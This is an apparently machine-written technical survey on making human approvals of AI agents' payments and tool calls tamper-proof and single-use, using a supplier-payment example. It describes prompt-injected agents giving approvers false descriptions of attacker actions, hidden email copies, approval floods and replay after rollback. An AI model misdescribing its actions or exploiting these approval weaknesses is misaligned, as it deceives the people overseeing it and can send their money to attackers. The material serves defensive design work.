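| Tag | A fixed name for this type of approval | A signature made for another purpose won't fit |
| h | The digest of the $500 order | The approval won't fit another order |
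| Approval identifier | The number of this pending request | The approval won't fit another request |
| Nonce | A value used only once | The gateway can recognise a copy |
| Grant digest | Empty, because the user is approving one payment | Nobody can turn the approval into a standing permission |

The gateway gives each field a name instead of joining the values end to end. If it joined them, identifier 12 with nonce 3 and identifier 1 with nonce 23 would both become 123, and one signature could be valid for two different approvals.

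### If someone changes the payee

Suppose the user approves the payment, and an attacker who controls the payments worker then replaces Northgate's account number. The altered order has a different digest, h′. The phone signed a challenge that contains h, so its signature doesn't match a challenge that contains h′, and the attacker would need the user's phone to make a new signature. The attacker also has no known practical way to find a different order with the same SHA-256 digest. In ASU, the gateway compares the two digests, reports a mismatch and doesn't make the payment.

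Tying an approval to one exact action doesn't help if an attacker has manipulated the orchestrator into requesting a transfer to the attacker's account from the start. The user then has to notice the wrong account number on the approval card.

ASU's card lists every recipient or account in its title, so an extra one can't be buried among less important details. The gateway makes invisible characters visible and marks any text it has shortened. It keeps field names chosen by the agent apart from its own labels, because an agent could otherwise name a field "Verified payee". It also displays values so that two different orders never produce the same card. Any explanation the agent adds appears in a closed box marked as untrusted.

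### When the order contains references

An orchestrator that holds only references can't write an accurate card, because it doesn't have the values they stand for. It might order a payment of $VAR4 to $VAR3, which would mean nothing to the user. Trusted code has to look up the two values, display them on the card and include them in the digest. If the digest covered only the names, someone could replace the value stored as $VAR3 after the user had approved the payment. An approval for "Northgate's recorded account" has the same gap.

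*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, April 2026) proposes the closest published design, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol. The agent puts a reference in place of a password or other credential, and trusted code substitutes the real one after the user approves the action. The approval must cover every field that affects what the credential will do, but it can cover longer content, such as a document, through its digest. Yu and colleagues use references only for credentials. References might also work for account numbers and invoices, but this is an inference from the design, and they didn't test it.

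A computer can identify a document by its digest, but a person approving it also needs to see what it contains. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, an undated set of lecture slides, gives the example of a program that publishes a make-up quiz. The approval includes the student, the opening and closing times and the digest of the questions. Just before publishing, the program checks that the recipient list still resolves to the same student and that the content is unchanged. If anything differs, it stops and prepares a new request.

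The office assistant needs a similar check. Running the stored order prevents a thief from swapping the account number, but if Northgate really does change banks between the approval and the payment, the stored order will contain the old number. The gateway should detect that the supplier record has changed and request a new approval, instead of paying the old account or switching to the new one without the user's approval.

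Looking up references also puts text written by third parties on the card. The orchestrator is still protected if the gateway returns only whether the payment went ahead. But if the approver is a language model, invoice text would enter its context and might influence its decision. It would presumably be safer to show an automated approver only short values of fixed types and to give it no tools.

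### Approving the use of a password

Agents often hold passwords and access tokens, so one successful injection can give an attacker lasting access to an account. SUDP keeps these secrets in a separate program called a custodian. The payments worker would propose the Northgate payment, the user's device would sign a digest of it together with a fresh random value, and the custodian would log in to the bank and pay.

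When the user's device signs the approval, it also produces a key that the custodian needs to decrypt the stored login credentials. A thief who copies the custodian's files therefore can't use the credentials without the device. The credentials are still briefly exposed in the custodian's memory during the payment, and SUDP needs special hardware to protect them there.

Yu and colleagues prove that the protocol prevents the agent from getting the secret or causing an action that the user didn't authorise. The proof depends on developers meeting three conditions: the standard form must include every field that matters, trusted software must show the user all of them, and nothing the agent supplies later may affect the action. Meeting these conditions would probably take most of the effort in building this for a real bank's payment system. A prototype took 1.21 milliseconds per call, compared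 with 0.45 for a direct call, but this excludes the time a real signing device would add and the time the user takes to decide. They report no tests of the system under attack.

### Microsoft's approval design

Microsoft's *Securing MCP* introduces the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project for enforcing policies on agents' tool calls. The toolkit includes an approval design, Architecture Decision Record (ADR) 0030, accepted in June 2026. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the design ties each approval to a digest of the whole action and blocks anything it can't validate. It also doesn't let a language model's opinion replace a required human approval.

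They tested the toolkit's code and called it the strongest outside design in their study. When they changed an action after approval, the toolkit did not run it. They found a smaller problem: the toolkit writes decimal numbers in Python's own format, so for three of five sample numbers, a checking program in another language would compute a different digest. This could block a legitimate payment but wouldn't let a false one through, and storing $500 as 50,000 cents avoids the problem. The toolkit also accepted 50 pending requests at once, because it leaves developers to limit floods of requests.

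### Signed purchases

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to let shopping agents buy things for their users. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyses version 0.2, from April 2026.

Suppose the office assistant buys $500 worth of paper from Northgate. Northgate signs a description of the finished order, and a digest of this description goes into two signed statements called mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows Northgate that the user authorised the purchase, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the user authorised the payment. The user reads and approves both on a "trusted surface", software that doesn't rely on a language model. The mandates are signed with either the user's credential or a key held by the agent's provider. Because both contain the same digest, nobody can attach the payment to another order.

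The user can also sign a set of limits and let the agent buy without them. The agent then signs each purchase with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check that the purchase stays within the limits. In this mode, no person sees the final order before payment.

Aviv and colleagues conclude that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase is what the user wanted. The mandates protect an order once somebody has signed it, but not the catalogue entries, tool results and messages that led the agent to choose it. A false product listing could lead the agent to the wrong paper, and the user might then sign a valid mandate for it. The researchers list 48 threats and rate eight as high risk in at least one of five AP2 setups. No complete public AP2 service existed, so they built a testbed, and their demonstrations on it covered all eight.

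*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined the specifications of AP2 and three other payment protocols mathematically and, according to a summary by Kodathala and colleagues, found consistency problems across the four. Their own tests of AP2's code were more favourable, as it rejected every attempt to make a signed mandate cover a different payment. However, the sample card displays a name that the merchant chooses, while the mandate depends on the merchant's identifier, so two merchants could look identical to the user even though the signature would distinguish them.

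### Approvals in a web browser

A payment on a website is harder to describe than an order with named fields, because the page's code determines what each button does. A button labelled "Save draft" may submit a form that transfers money. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes software that ignores the label and reads the recipient, the amount and the site that will receive the form from the form itself. The software displays these details in the browser's own interface, which the page can't alter, and adds a warning if the user's request didn't mention the recipient or the amount. When the browser sends the form, the software compares the outgoing recipient and amount with the approved ones and stops the action if either differs.

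The tests covered 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. Attacks succeeded in 78% of trials without approvals, in 72% when the approver saw only the button's label, and in none with the new card. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks with the card, compared with 80% without approvals.

The 0% came from a simulated approver that refused every action carrying a warning, and no person took part. The result shows that the software put a warning on the attacks that reached it, but not that a user would act on the warning. Two models account for 248 of the 293 trials in the main comparison. The other models, including GPT-4.1, which the researchers tested separately, had 7 to 20 trials each.

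The recheck also covers less than a digest of the whole action would. It would catch a new payee, but apparently not a changed message in an email to the same recipient. The published procedure stores only one recipient for each form, so the card for a form with two recipients could be incomplete.

| Design | What the approval covers | Who or what signs it | What displays the card |
|---|---|---|---|
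| ASU | Every detail of the call | The user's phone | A page from the gateway |
| SUDP | One operation, with longer content as a digest | The user's device | Trusted software on the user's side |
| ADR 0030 | Every detail of the action | No signature from the user | Whatever the developer provides |
| AP2 | The merchant's signed order | The user's credential or the agent provider's key | A trusted surface |
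| Verifiable Action Card | Mainly the recipient and amount | No signature | The browser's own interface |

The designs that cover every detail are better for the office assistant's supplier payments, since a payment may also include an invoice number or a message. A user signature matters mainly if the company may later have to prove to its bank that the user approved the payment.

### What the proofs assume

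Kodathala and colleagues checked ASU with Tamarin, a program that searches for either a proof that a protocol has some property or an attack that violates it. In their model, the attacker controls the agent completely and can make it request any action, write any explanation and send the gateway any message. Tamarin proved that whenever an action runs, the user has approved that exact action, and that each approval allows at most one action to run. It also proved that anyone with the user's public key can check which digest the phone signed.

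The full analysis has 53 statements across seven models, some of which are deliberately weaker designs. Tamarin gave the expected result for all 53. The main guarantee depends on three assumptions, and Tamarin found an attack when any one of them was removed.

| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The user decides from the trusted part of the card | The agent's explanation describes a small payment to a friend, and the user approves a large one to the attacker |
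| Only the user can register the first device | The agent registers its own device and approves its own orders |
| The page that requests the signature shows the matching card | The page displays one payment and has the phone sign another |

The last assumption is needed because the phone doesn't display what it signs. The Tamarin analysis also showed that the signature still correctly identifies the order when a false explanation or a deceptive page misleads the user.

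No proof can establish the assumption about the user's decision, because it concerns human behaviour. The model also leaves out the free text that a standing permission may allow to vary. It covers the protocol but not the roughly 5,600 lines of code in the gateway, so a programming mistake could still break the guarantee.

### What the trials found

The researchers built ASU and eight alternatives, including no approval at all, into one gateway to compare them fairly. In 27,108 scripted trials, a fully compromised agent tried techniques such as changing an approved action or describing it falsely. Simulated people decided whether to approve. One simulated person read the main fields of each card and missed differences at rates the researchers chose, such as 20% for a small change in an email address and 5% for an obviously different address.

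Changing the action after approval and reusing the approval both worked every time when the user had approved only a session, but never worked against ASU. Comparing digests should block both attacks, and these results confirm that the software makes the comparison.

The trials of false descriptions are more informative. They used AgentDojo to replay the correct tool calls for each task, with the attacker's calls inserted among them, and covered 609 pairs of a user's task and an attack. The agent always described the attacker's action as the one the user wanted. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

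| Simulated approver | Card written by the agent | Trusted card with the agent's explanation | Trusted card without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares everything shown with the task | 54% | 3% | 3% |
| Believes the agent's text when it appears | 54% | 54% | 5% |

For the careful approver, the trusted card stopped all but 3% of attacks. Those 3% were actions that the gateway's rules allowed without approval, such as opening a web page. Kodathala and colleagues treat 3% as the best possible case because this approver compares the whole card with the correct answer and never makes a mistake. The 54% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points because the 609 pairs came from only 26 different attacks.

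For a simulated approver who trusts the agent's text, the approval card gave no protection until the researchers removed the explanation. Marking the explanation as untrusted and closing the box that held it made no difference, because the simulated approver read it anyway. The office assistant could leave the explanation out, since an approval card for a payment that shows the payee, account, amount and invoice number hardly needs one from the orchestrator.

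The card also has to show the whole action. Some banks' approval screens show only the payee and the amount. When the agent's descriptions were honest and the approver sometimes missed details, a similarly short card let 20% of attacks through, compared with 6% for the full card. The additional attacks that got through changed details the short card left out, such as the text of an email.

### Language models as approvers

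Kodathala and colleagues also tested 15 models from nine companies as approvers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol Pro. Each model saw the user's request and one proposed action, along with either the agent's description or a trusted card, then approved or refused the action. The test included 23 attacks and 11 harmless actions and, with repetitions, produced 6,120 decisions.

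In one attack, the user asks the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent adds a hidden copy to another address. The agent describes the email accurately except for the copy. All 15 models approved the email when given this description but refused it when they saw the card, which listed both addresses.

The models refused 30% of the attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the trusted card. The weakest model with the card caught 90%, while the best without it caught 52%. A more capable approver can't make up for a bad description, because several of the descriptions contained no sign of the attack. With the card, the models caught the fewest attacks, 88%, when the attacker's value was visible but plausible, such as an account number with two digits swapped.

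The models also refused 16% of the harmless actions when they saw the trusted card, but none when they saw the agent's description. Most of these refusals occurred because the researchers had replaced message text with placeholders such as "report placeholder", which appeared on the card but not in the description. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the models gave the placeholder as the reason, for example because the email didn't seem to contain the report that the user wanted. Without those, the refusal rate would be about 2%. The placeholders don't explain the success against attacks, because the models would still have caught 92% of attacks if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder had counted as a failure.

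The models differed greatly in how often they refused harmless actions. Gemini 4 Argon refused none and caught every attack, while GPT-6 Luna Pro refused 39%. Unlike the simulated person who believed the agent, the models read the trusted fields even when the agent's explanation was present, and removing that explanation changed almost none of their decisions. The results are encouraging for automated approval, but the test had only 34 handwritten examples, and the attackers didn't adapt their text to each model.

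### The second device

ASU asks for approval on the user's phone, which adds cost and inconvenience. Its evaluation compared this with showing the same trusted card on the agent's own computer, with no phone and no signature. The results were identical in every AgentDojo comparison and in 137 of 140 scripted ones. The three differences came from ASU's option to approve similar actions in future, which the version without a phone didn't offer.

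With that option, the success rate of attacks that tried to reuse an earlier permission fell from 20% to 0% for the simulated person who sometimes missed a changed recipient, because the permission named the recipient exactly. For a careless person, who approved 30% of requests without reading them, the rate rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless click authorised several later actions.

No experiment let the attacker take over the computer's display, so none tested whether the phone helps in that situation. The case for the phone is that malicious code on the agent's computer could alter or answer a card shown there, and that approvals need a signature outsiders can check. A small company whose agents run in a well-isolated service may reasonably decide that a trusted card on the user's ordinary screen is enough for $500 invoices.

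### Floods and tired approvers

A flood of up to 30 approval requests always succeeded against the simulated user who sometimes missed details when the gateway had no limits. ASU allows one pending card per session and six calls a minute, and it locks an agent out after three refusals. Floods still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time under these limits, because each request that was still allowed gave the attacker another chance. The designs that tied approvals to exact actions all did equally badly, since binding can't help once the user has approved the attacker's real request.

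Approval requests can also tire people during ordinary use. The coding task that Wang and colleagues described produced dozens of them. ASU averaged 0.75 approval requests per task in the AgentDojo tasks without attacks, and the browser card needed 0.94 approvals per legitimate task, neither of which seems high.

Kodathala and colleagues modelled a user who becomes more likely to approve with each request in a session. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time if the gateway asked about nothing, 35% if it asked about everything, and 31% if it asked only about amounts and new payees. But asking less also let some attacks through without approval, and these made up 25 of those 31 percentage points. The ranking changed when the researchers assumed a different rate of fatigue, so a company can't use these numbers to decide how often to ask.

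There is much less evidence about real people. Irshad and colleagues cite long-standing research on security warnings, which found that people ignore warnings they see often or don't understand, and respond better to clear and specific ones. That research was mostly about people's own actions, such as visiting a dangerous website, rather than requests from an agent working for them. Neither the ASU study nor the browser study included human approvers, so their results don't show how often a busy person would notice a wrong account number on a truthful card, or how quickly that person would stop checking after approving the same supplier every week.

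## How do approvals and messages get used twice, and what prevents it?

Replay means reusing a valid message or approval. An approval tied to one exact payment still permits that payment after it has been made, so anyone who can present the approval again may get another $500 sent to Northgate.

### A copy of a genuine message

Suppose the orchestrator signs an order for the Northgate payment and the payments worker carries it out. A copy of the order then arrives, perhaps from an attacker who found it in a log, or from a message queue that sometimes delivers messages twice. The copy is identical to the original, so its signature is also valid. *LLM Agent Communication Protocol (LACP) Requires Urgent Standardization* (2025) reports a small test in which a server was sent the same valid message twice. The signature passed both times, and the server rejected the copy only because it had recorded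 the message's transaction number.

A sender can include several fields that help the receiver recognise a copy, and each has a gap.

| Field | What the receiver checks | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | It has not accepted this value before | The receiver may have forgotten the value |
| Expiry time | The deadline has not passed | A copy may arrive before the deadline |
| Named recipient | The message is addressed to this receiver | A copy may go to the same receiver |
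| Sequence number | This is the next number from this sender | Genuine messages may arrive out of order |

Naming the recipient in an order matters because receivers often keep separate records of the nonces they have seen. If the company ran two payments workers and the order named neither, an attacker could send a copy to each, and the nonce would be new to both. Sequence numbers save storage because the receiver stores only the last number from each sender, but they work badly when several programs send under one name. Two copies of the orchestrator might both number an order 41, and the receiver would reject one of them.

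The receiver can also choose the nonce. *Knowledge and Security* (2013) explains the classical version, in which each party generates a large random number and accepts a reply only if it contains that number. A reply from an earlier session contains a different number, so it is rejected. The receiver has to remember only the numbers it is still waiting for, but the exchange usually needs an extra message.

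### What the receiver has to remember

Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, combines a nonce with a time limit. It first checks that the message's timestamp falls within a window, 300 seconds by default, then checks the authentication code and looks for the nonce in a shared store. The store can delete old nonces because a late copy would fail the time check anyway. If the store deleted them after 200 seconds, the gateway would accept a copy during the remaining 100.

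The store checks for the nonce and records it in a single operation. If these were separate steps, two copies arriving together could both pass the check before the store recorded the nonce.

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) describes a similar record for agents that pass a task along a chain. Each message carries a task identifier and a step number. An honest agent executes at most one step for each such pair, and keeps the pair on record until the task's deadline has passed. A dishonest agent can still sign two versions of one step and send them to different agents, neither of which has seen the step before. If both versions run to completion, the user receives two results and can forward them to an auditor. The auditor can identify the responsible agent from the two signatures, but the company may already have paid twice.

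A receiver that keeps nonces only in working memory loses them when it restarts, and then accepts any replayed message that hasn't expired. Restoring the nonce store from a backup has a similar effect, because the backup lacks the nonces recorded after it was made. One safe response is to reject every message signed before the restart, although this also rejects some genuine ones.

### Approvals that return after a rollback

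Agent runtimes save the state of a task so that they can resume it after a pause or a crash. In their audit of ten runtimes, Kodathala and colleagues tried to reuse approvals by repeating the approved call, applying the approval to another call, and rolling the saved state back to an earlier point and resuming from there. After the rollback, the approved call ran twice in five runtimes: the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph, Google ADK, Agno and Pydantic AI.

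The approvals in these runtimes carried no nonce or expiry. The only record that an approval had been used was in the saved state, so restoring an earlier state erased it. The OpenAI Agents SDK had passed the audit's binding test, but binding does not prevent this reuse, because the second payment matches the approval as well as the first. The approval features of CrewAI and AutoGen that passed the single-use test require a new approval for every call.

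Agno releases 3.0.9 and 3.0.10 ran an action again if someone just repeated the approved call. Release 3.1.3 ran it once in that case, but a rollback still caused a second run.

An attacker needs some way to cause a rollback, but ordinary crash recovery can also cause one. *ACRFence* (2026) tested the effects of restoring a checkpoint in Claude Code, running on the open model Qwen3-32B, with simulated services that included a bank that detected duplicates by their identifiers. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate action, and none of the ten trials without one did. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, explains that duplicate detection can fail after a restore because the agent writes a slightly different request, which the outside service treats as new. Researchers have done little to make rollback safe, as only 27 of the 435 works in the survey have any rollback mechanism.

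The record of used approvals therefore has to be stored outside the state that a rollback restores. *ACRFence* prevents a restore from repeating an irreversible action or making a used credential valid again. *ElephantAgent* (2026) keeps an outside ledger of the agent's latest authorised state and rejects an older copy before the agent can plan or act on it. In the office assistant, the gateway can keep the record of approvals, and restoring the orchestrator's conversation from an hour ago should leave that record unchanged.

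### One approval, two tokens

Remembering every nonce does not prevent a repeated payment if the system issues a new token for an old approval. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a $500 transfer that the user has confirmed once. In the office assistant, the gateway would issue a single-use token, z₁, and the payments worker would use it to pay Northgate. If the bank's acknowledgement gets lost, the orchestrator requests the payment again. The gateway has recorded only that z₁ is spent, so it issues a new token, z₂, and Northgate receives another $500.

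Xu and colleagues define semantic replay as carrying out one authorisation more often than allowed, even though each token issued for it works only once. A worker can do this by using several tokens once each, and every signature can still be valid.

One experiment measured how often agents ask again when the outcome of an action is uncertain. It tested agents from three model families on 282 high-risk actions, with four kinds of uncertainty about the outcome. Each combination was run three times, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agents made an equivalent request again in 4,036 of them, or 39.8%.

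| What left the outcome uncertain | Runs with an equivalent repeated request |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58.0% |
| Timeout | 46.0% |
| Ambiguous result | 31.0% |
| Delegation or restart | 24.0% |

The rate varied little between the model families, from 36.0% to 44.0%, but the paper's main text doesn't name the models. Every run had an uncertain outcome, so 39.8% is not the rate to expect in ordinary work. Asking again is not necessarily a mistake by the agent, because the first payment may have failed. The repeated request becomes dangerous when the issuer grants it, and an issuer that tracked only token identifiers created a new token for every repeated request.

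Xu and colleagues also tested SUDP, the protocol in which a custodian uses the user's password after an approval. It blocked every second use of the same grant but allowed a new grant for the same confirmation in all 282 test workflows. This result applies where software can obtain another grant without going back to the user. SUDP as its designers describe it has the user's device sign each operation, so a repeat should at least produce another approval request.

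### Counting uses of the approval

Xu and colleagues' defence, CapLease, keeps a durable record of the approval itself, whatever tokens the system issues for it. It identifies an authorisation by three things:

α = (σ, eᵤ, b)

Here σ is the action, including the user, the operation, all its details and the resource it affects. The confirmation, eᵤ, identifies one decision by the user. The budget, b, is the number of times the action may run.

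A ledger, a database whose records survive crashes, holds at most one record for each combination of σ and eᵤ. If the orchestrator asks again after a lost acknowledgement, it gets the existing record and no additional budget. Moving the job to another worker or session doesn't create a new record either. If a worker delegates part of the authorisation, the delegated part comes out of the same budget.

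Each permitted use has a slot in the record, and the slot passes through three states:

1. **Issued.** The slot is available.
2. **Prepared.** A worker has claimed the slot and may now contact the bank. The ledger gives the slot an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the bank perform the request once however often it arrives. The key is k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool), a digest of the record's identifier ν, the slot's number j and the name of the tool, so every retry of the same slot has the same key.
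3. **Committed.** The bank has returned a receipt containing k.

Xu and colleagues show that the number of real payments can't exceed the budget:

effects ≤ admissions ≤ issues ≤ b

The ledger never issues more than b slots because it keeps one record per confirmation and counts the slots in it. There can't be more admissions than issued slots because each slot can change from issued to prepared only once, in a single indivisible step. There can't be more effects than admissions because all retries of a slot carry the same key, and the bank acts on each key only once.

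### Two workers and one crash

Suppose the user has approved one Northgate payment, so b = 1, and the orchestrator has given the job to two copies of the payments worker, A and B.

1. Both copies ask for the authorisation. The ledger creates one record with one issued slot and gives both the same record.
2. Both try to claim the slot at 10:04. The ledger handles A's request first and marks the slot as prepared. B's request fails because the slot is no longer available.
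3. A sends the order to the bank with the key k. The bank pays Northgate $500, and A crashes before it can record the receipt.
4. A restarts and finds the slot still marked as prepared. It can't tell whether the bank has paid, so it sends the same order again with the same k.
5. The bank recognises k and returns the original receipt without paying again. The ledger checks the receipt and marks the slot as committed.

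If A had crashed before the order reached the bank, the retry would have made the payment for the first time. The same recovery works in both cases, so A can retry without finding out whether the order arrived. The ledger has to mark the slot as prepared before A contacts the bank, because the ledger and the bank can't update their records in one joint step. If the ledger marked the slot only after the receipt arrived, B could claim it while A's payment was on its way.

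Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the software at twelve points in 12,000 test schedules. No payment or other effect was duplicated when the receiving service honoured the key. The checks took 0.92 milliseconds on average. CapLease also has to recognise the same action when an agent writes it differently, and tool-specific rules reduced the share of equivalent calls it missed from 13.9% to 0.9%.

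CapLease limits how often an approved action runs, but this guarantee depends on correct information from the rest of the system. A mistake about which actions need approval defeats it. In tests where tools with side effects were wrongly marked as read-only, unsafe actions got through in 9,302 of 9,584 cases.

### The ledger matters more than the token

CapLease gives the worker a signed copy of the authorisation. For comparison, Xu and colleagues built a Server Ledger that uses the same records and state changes but gives the worker only a reference to the record and checks everything on the server. Both designs prevented every duplicate in tests of concurrent use, crashes, delegation and repeated confirmations.

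Both designs did equally well because the stored state provides the protection. A signed copy shows what the user authorised, but not how much of the budget remains. The signed copy may be useful when separate components need to read the authorisation's limits. The office assistant already sends every payment through a gateway, so a table in the gateway's database would be simpler. Both designs assume that nobody restores an old copy of the ledger.

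Neither design can guarantee a single payment if the bank ignores the idempotency key. In the example with A and B, the ledger would still admit only one worker, but the bank would treat the retry in step 4 as a new order and pay another $500. Xu and colleagues ran this case as a check, and duplicates appeared as expected.

A service may also recognise an idempotency key for only a limited time. Resend, an email service, keeps its keys for 24 hours (Tong, Dai and Guo, *AID-Guard*, 2026). If the sender retries a confirmation email to a supplier on Monday after a failure on Friday, the supplier may get it twice.

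### When the first payment may still arrive

An idempotency key also fails to prevent a double payment if the retry uses a new key. Suppose the orchestrator treats the Northgate payment as failed and retries with a new key, but the first order was only delayed. The bank receives two orders with different keys and pays both.

AID-Guard, Tong and colleagues' system, keeps both attempts under one reservation. While the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in use and nobody can get a replacement. The software first asks the bank whether it has paid. If it hasn't, the bank must cancel the original order and reject it if it arrives late, which Tong and colleagues call a delivery fence. Only then can the software release the reservation or authorise exactly one replacement.

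The researchers tested this with the payment company Stripe, using its test mode, which moves no real money. In 30 trials, Stripe cancelled the first payment, refused a later attempt to confirm it, and accepted one replacement. In another 30, the researchers sent a confirmation and a cancellation at the same moment. The cancellation took effect first every time, so these trials didn't test what happens when the confirmation gets in just before it. Ten trials with Resend also produced no duplicates.

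It is less clear how much AID-Guard's own controls contributed. In a separate test with a simulated provider, removing the single-use rule or the delivery fence caused no duplicates, because the provider's built-in controls still stopped them.

The prototype raised the median time per action from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds. Strict approvals also reduced the number of harmless AgentDojo tasks completed, from 41 to 20 out of 48 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 42 to 25 with Qwen3 Max. Most of the additional failures with DeepSeek happened because the agent called a permitted tool with details that differed from the approved ones. In a later run, approvals that allowed some variation and three uses led to 22 and 26 completed tasks, compared with 12 and 17 under strict approvals. Allowing more uses per approval can therefore make the system more useful, but it also allows more repeats.

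When a service offers no way to look up or cancel a request, AID-Guard leaves the payment unresolved until a person investigates. That is reasonable for an occasional $500 transfer but could burden a company that makes hundreds a day.

### Approvals that go out of date

An unused approval can become invalid. The user might approve the Northgate payment at 10:00 and withdraw the approval at 10:03, while the order is waiting. The payee and amount haven't changed, so a comparison of digests would still pass. AID-Guard therefore rechecks the approval and the service's current state just before the action.

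Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gives a general rule for this last check, which he calls commit-time authorisation. When an action takes effect, the system must have one complete justification for it. The approval must still be in force and must cover that exact action, and the facts it relied on must still be true. Any required earlier steps must be finished, and nobody may have cancelled the part of the task that the action belongs to.

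These conditions must all hold for the same approval. Suppose one approval covers a payment to Northgate's old account and is still in force, while another covers the new account but the user has withdrawn it. A careless program might check separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval covers the new account. Both checks would pass, although no valid approval covers the payment. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this error only in cases he constructed.

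Out-of-date approvals have caused problems in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval remained in effect after a change such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy. In the other twelve, the product did something the approval had never covered. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so the collection can't show how common the problem is across products.

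He also tested whether models detect such changes themselves. He gave them 18 tasks and told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of those conditions changed. The table shows how often the models completed the task with an unauthorised action.

| Model | No signal | Model received a notice | Model could check the status |
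|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider refused some of the requests. GPT-5.6 Sol and both Claude models almost always stopped when they received a notice. A status tool helped much less when the model didn't use it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 in only 12. Without a signal, the model could not discover some of the changes, so the high figures in that column don't necessarily reflect carelessness.

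A notice can also come too late for the model to respond. In a test with the development framework LangChain, the approval went out of date after the model had requested an action but before the software ran it. LangChain's own approval step let through all 28 such actions. In matching runs with Santos-Grueiro's check in place, the software refused all 28.

The final check is harder when one service holds the approval and another performs the action, because the check and the action can't happen in one step. One solution is a reservation, a short-lived permission for one exact action, which the second service uses up as it acts. If the user withdraws the approval after the approval service issues a reservation, the reservation still works until it expires. A short lifetime reduces that risk but can block legitimate work. With sixteen workers running in one program on a desktop computer, almost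 none finished within a 100-millisecond limit, though about 95% did on a cloud machine when each worker had its own program.

Commit-time authorisation doesn't by itself make an approval single-use. If the Northgate approval is still in force and nothing relevant has changed, a repeated payment can meet every commit-time condition. To prevent this, the company has to declare the approval single-use and record its use together with the payment, so the office assistant needs the ledger as well as the commit-time check.

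Old tool results can cause similar mistakes. Suppose the database worker confirmed last week that a Northgate order was genuine, and that reply turns up again during this week's check. *TRAP* (2026) found that tying each result to the call that requested it stopped this kind of replay. Tying it only to the object it described did not work when the old and new results concerned the same object, as they would here.

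*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) adds a check after the action. Before the rest of the task can continue, its system compares what changed with what the user approved. In tests on twelve business tasks with deliberately introduced faults, the system rejected the wrong outcome in all 39 combinations of task and fault.

### When the user wants to pay twice

Northgate may send two genuine invoices for $500 in the same week. A system that blocked every identical payment would leave one unpaid, and blocking repeats for, say, 24 hours would only delay the problem.

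CapLease distinguishes a second payment from a repeated request because each new user decision has its own identifier, eᵤ. The ledger creates another record when the same action comes with a new confirmation. The user could also approve two payments at once, with b = 2. If the user's phone loses its connection and resends an approval, both copies need the same eᵤ, or one decision will authorise two payments. Including the invoice number in the order would also help, because the approval card would show which invoice each payment was for.

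A ledger doesn't prevent a double payment if the user approves the same invoice twice by mistake. After a lost acknowledgement, the orchestrator might ask for a new approval instead of retrying the old one. The user assumes that the first payment failed and agrees, the ledger correctly records a new decision, and Northgate receives $500 twice. The gateway could prevent this by checking with the bank whether the first payment went through before it asks the user again. If the bank can't confirm either way, the approval card should warn that the first payment may already have gone through.
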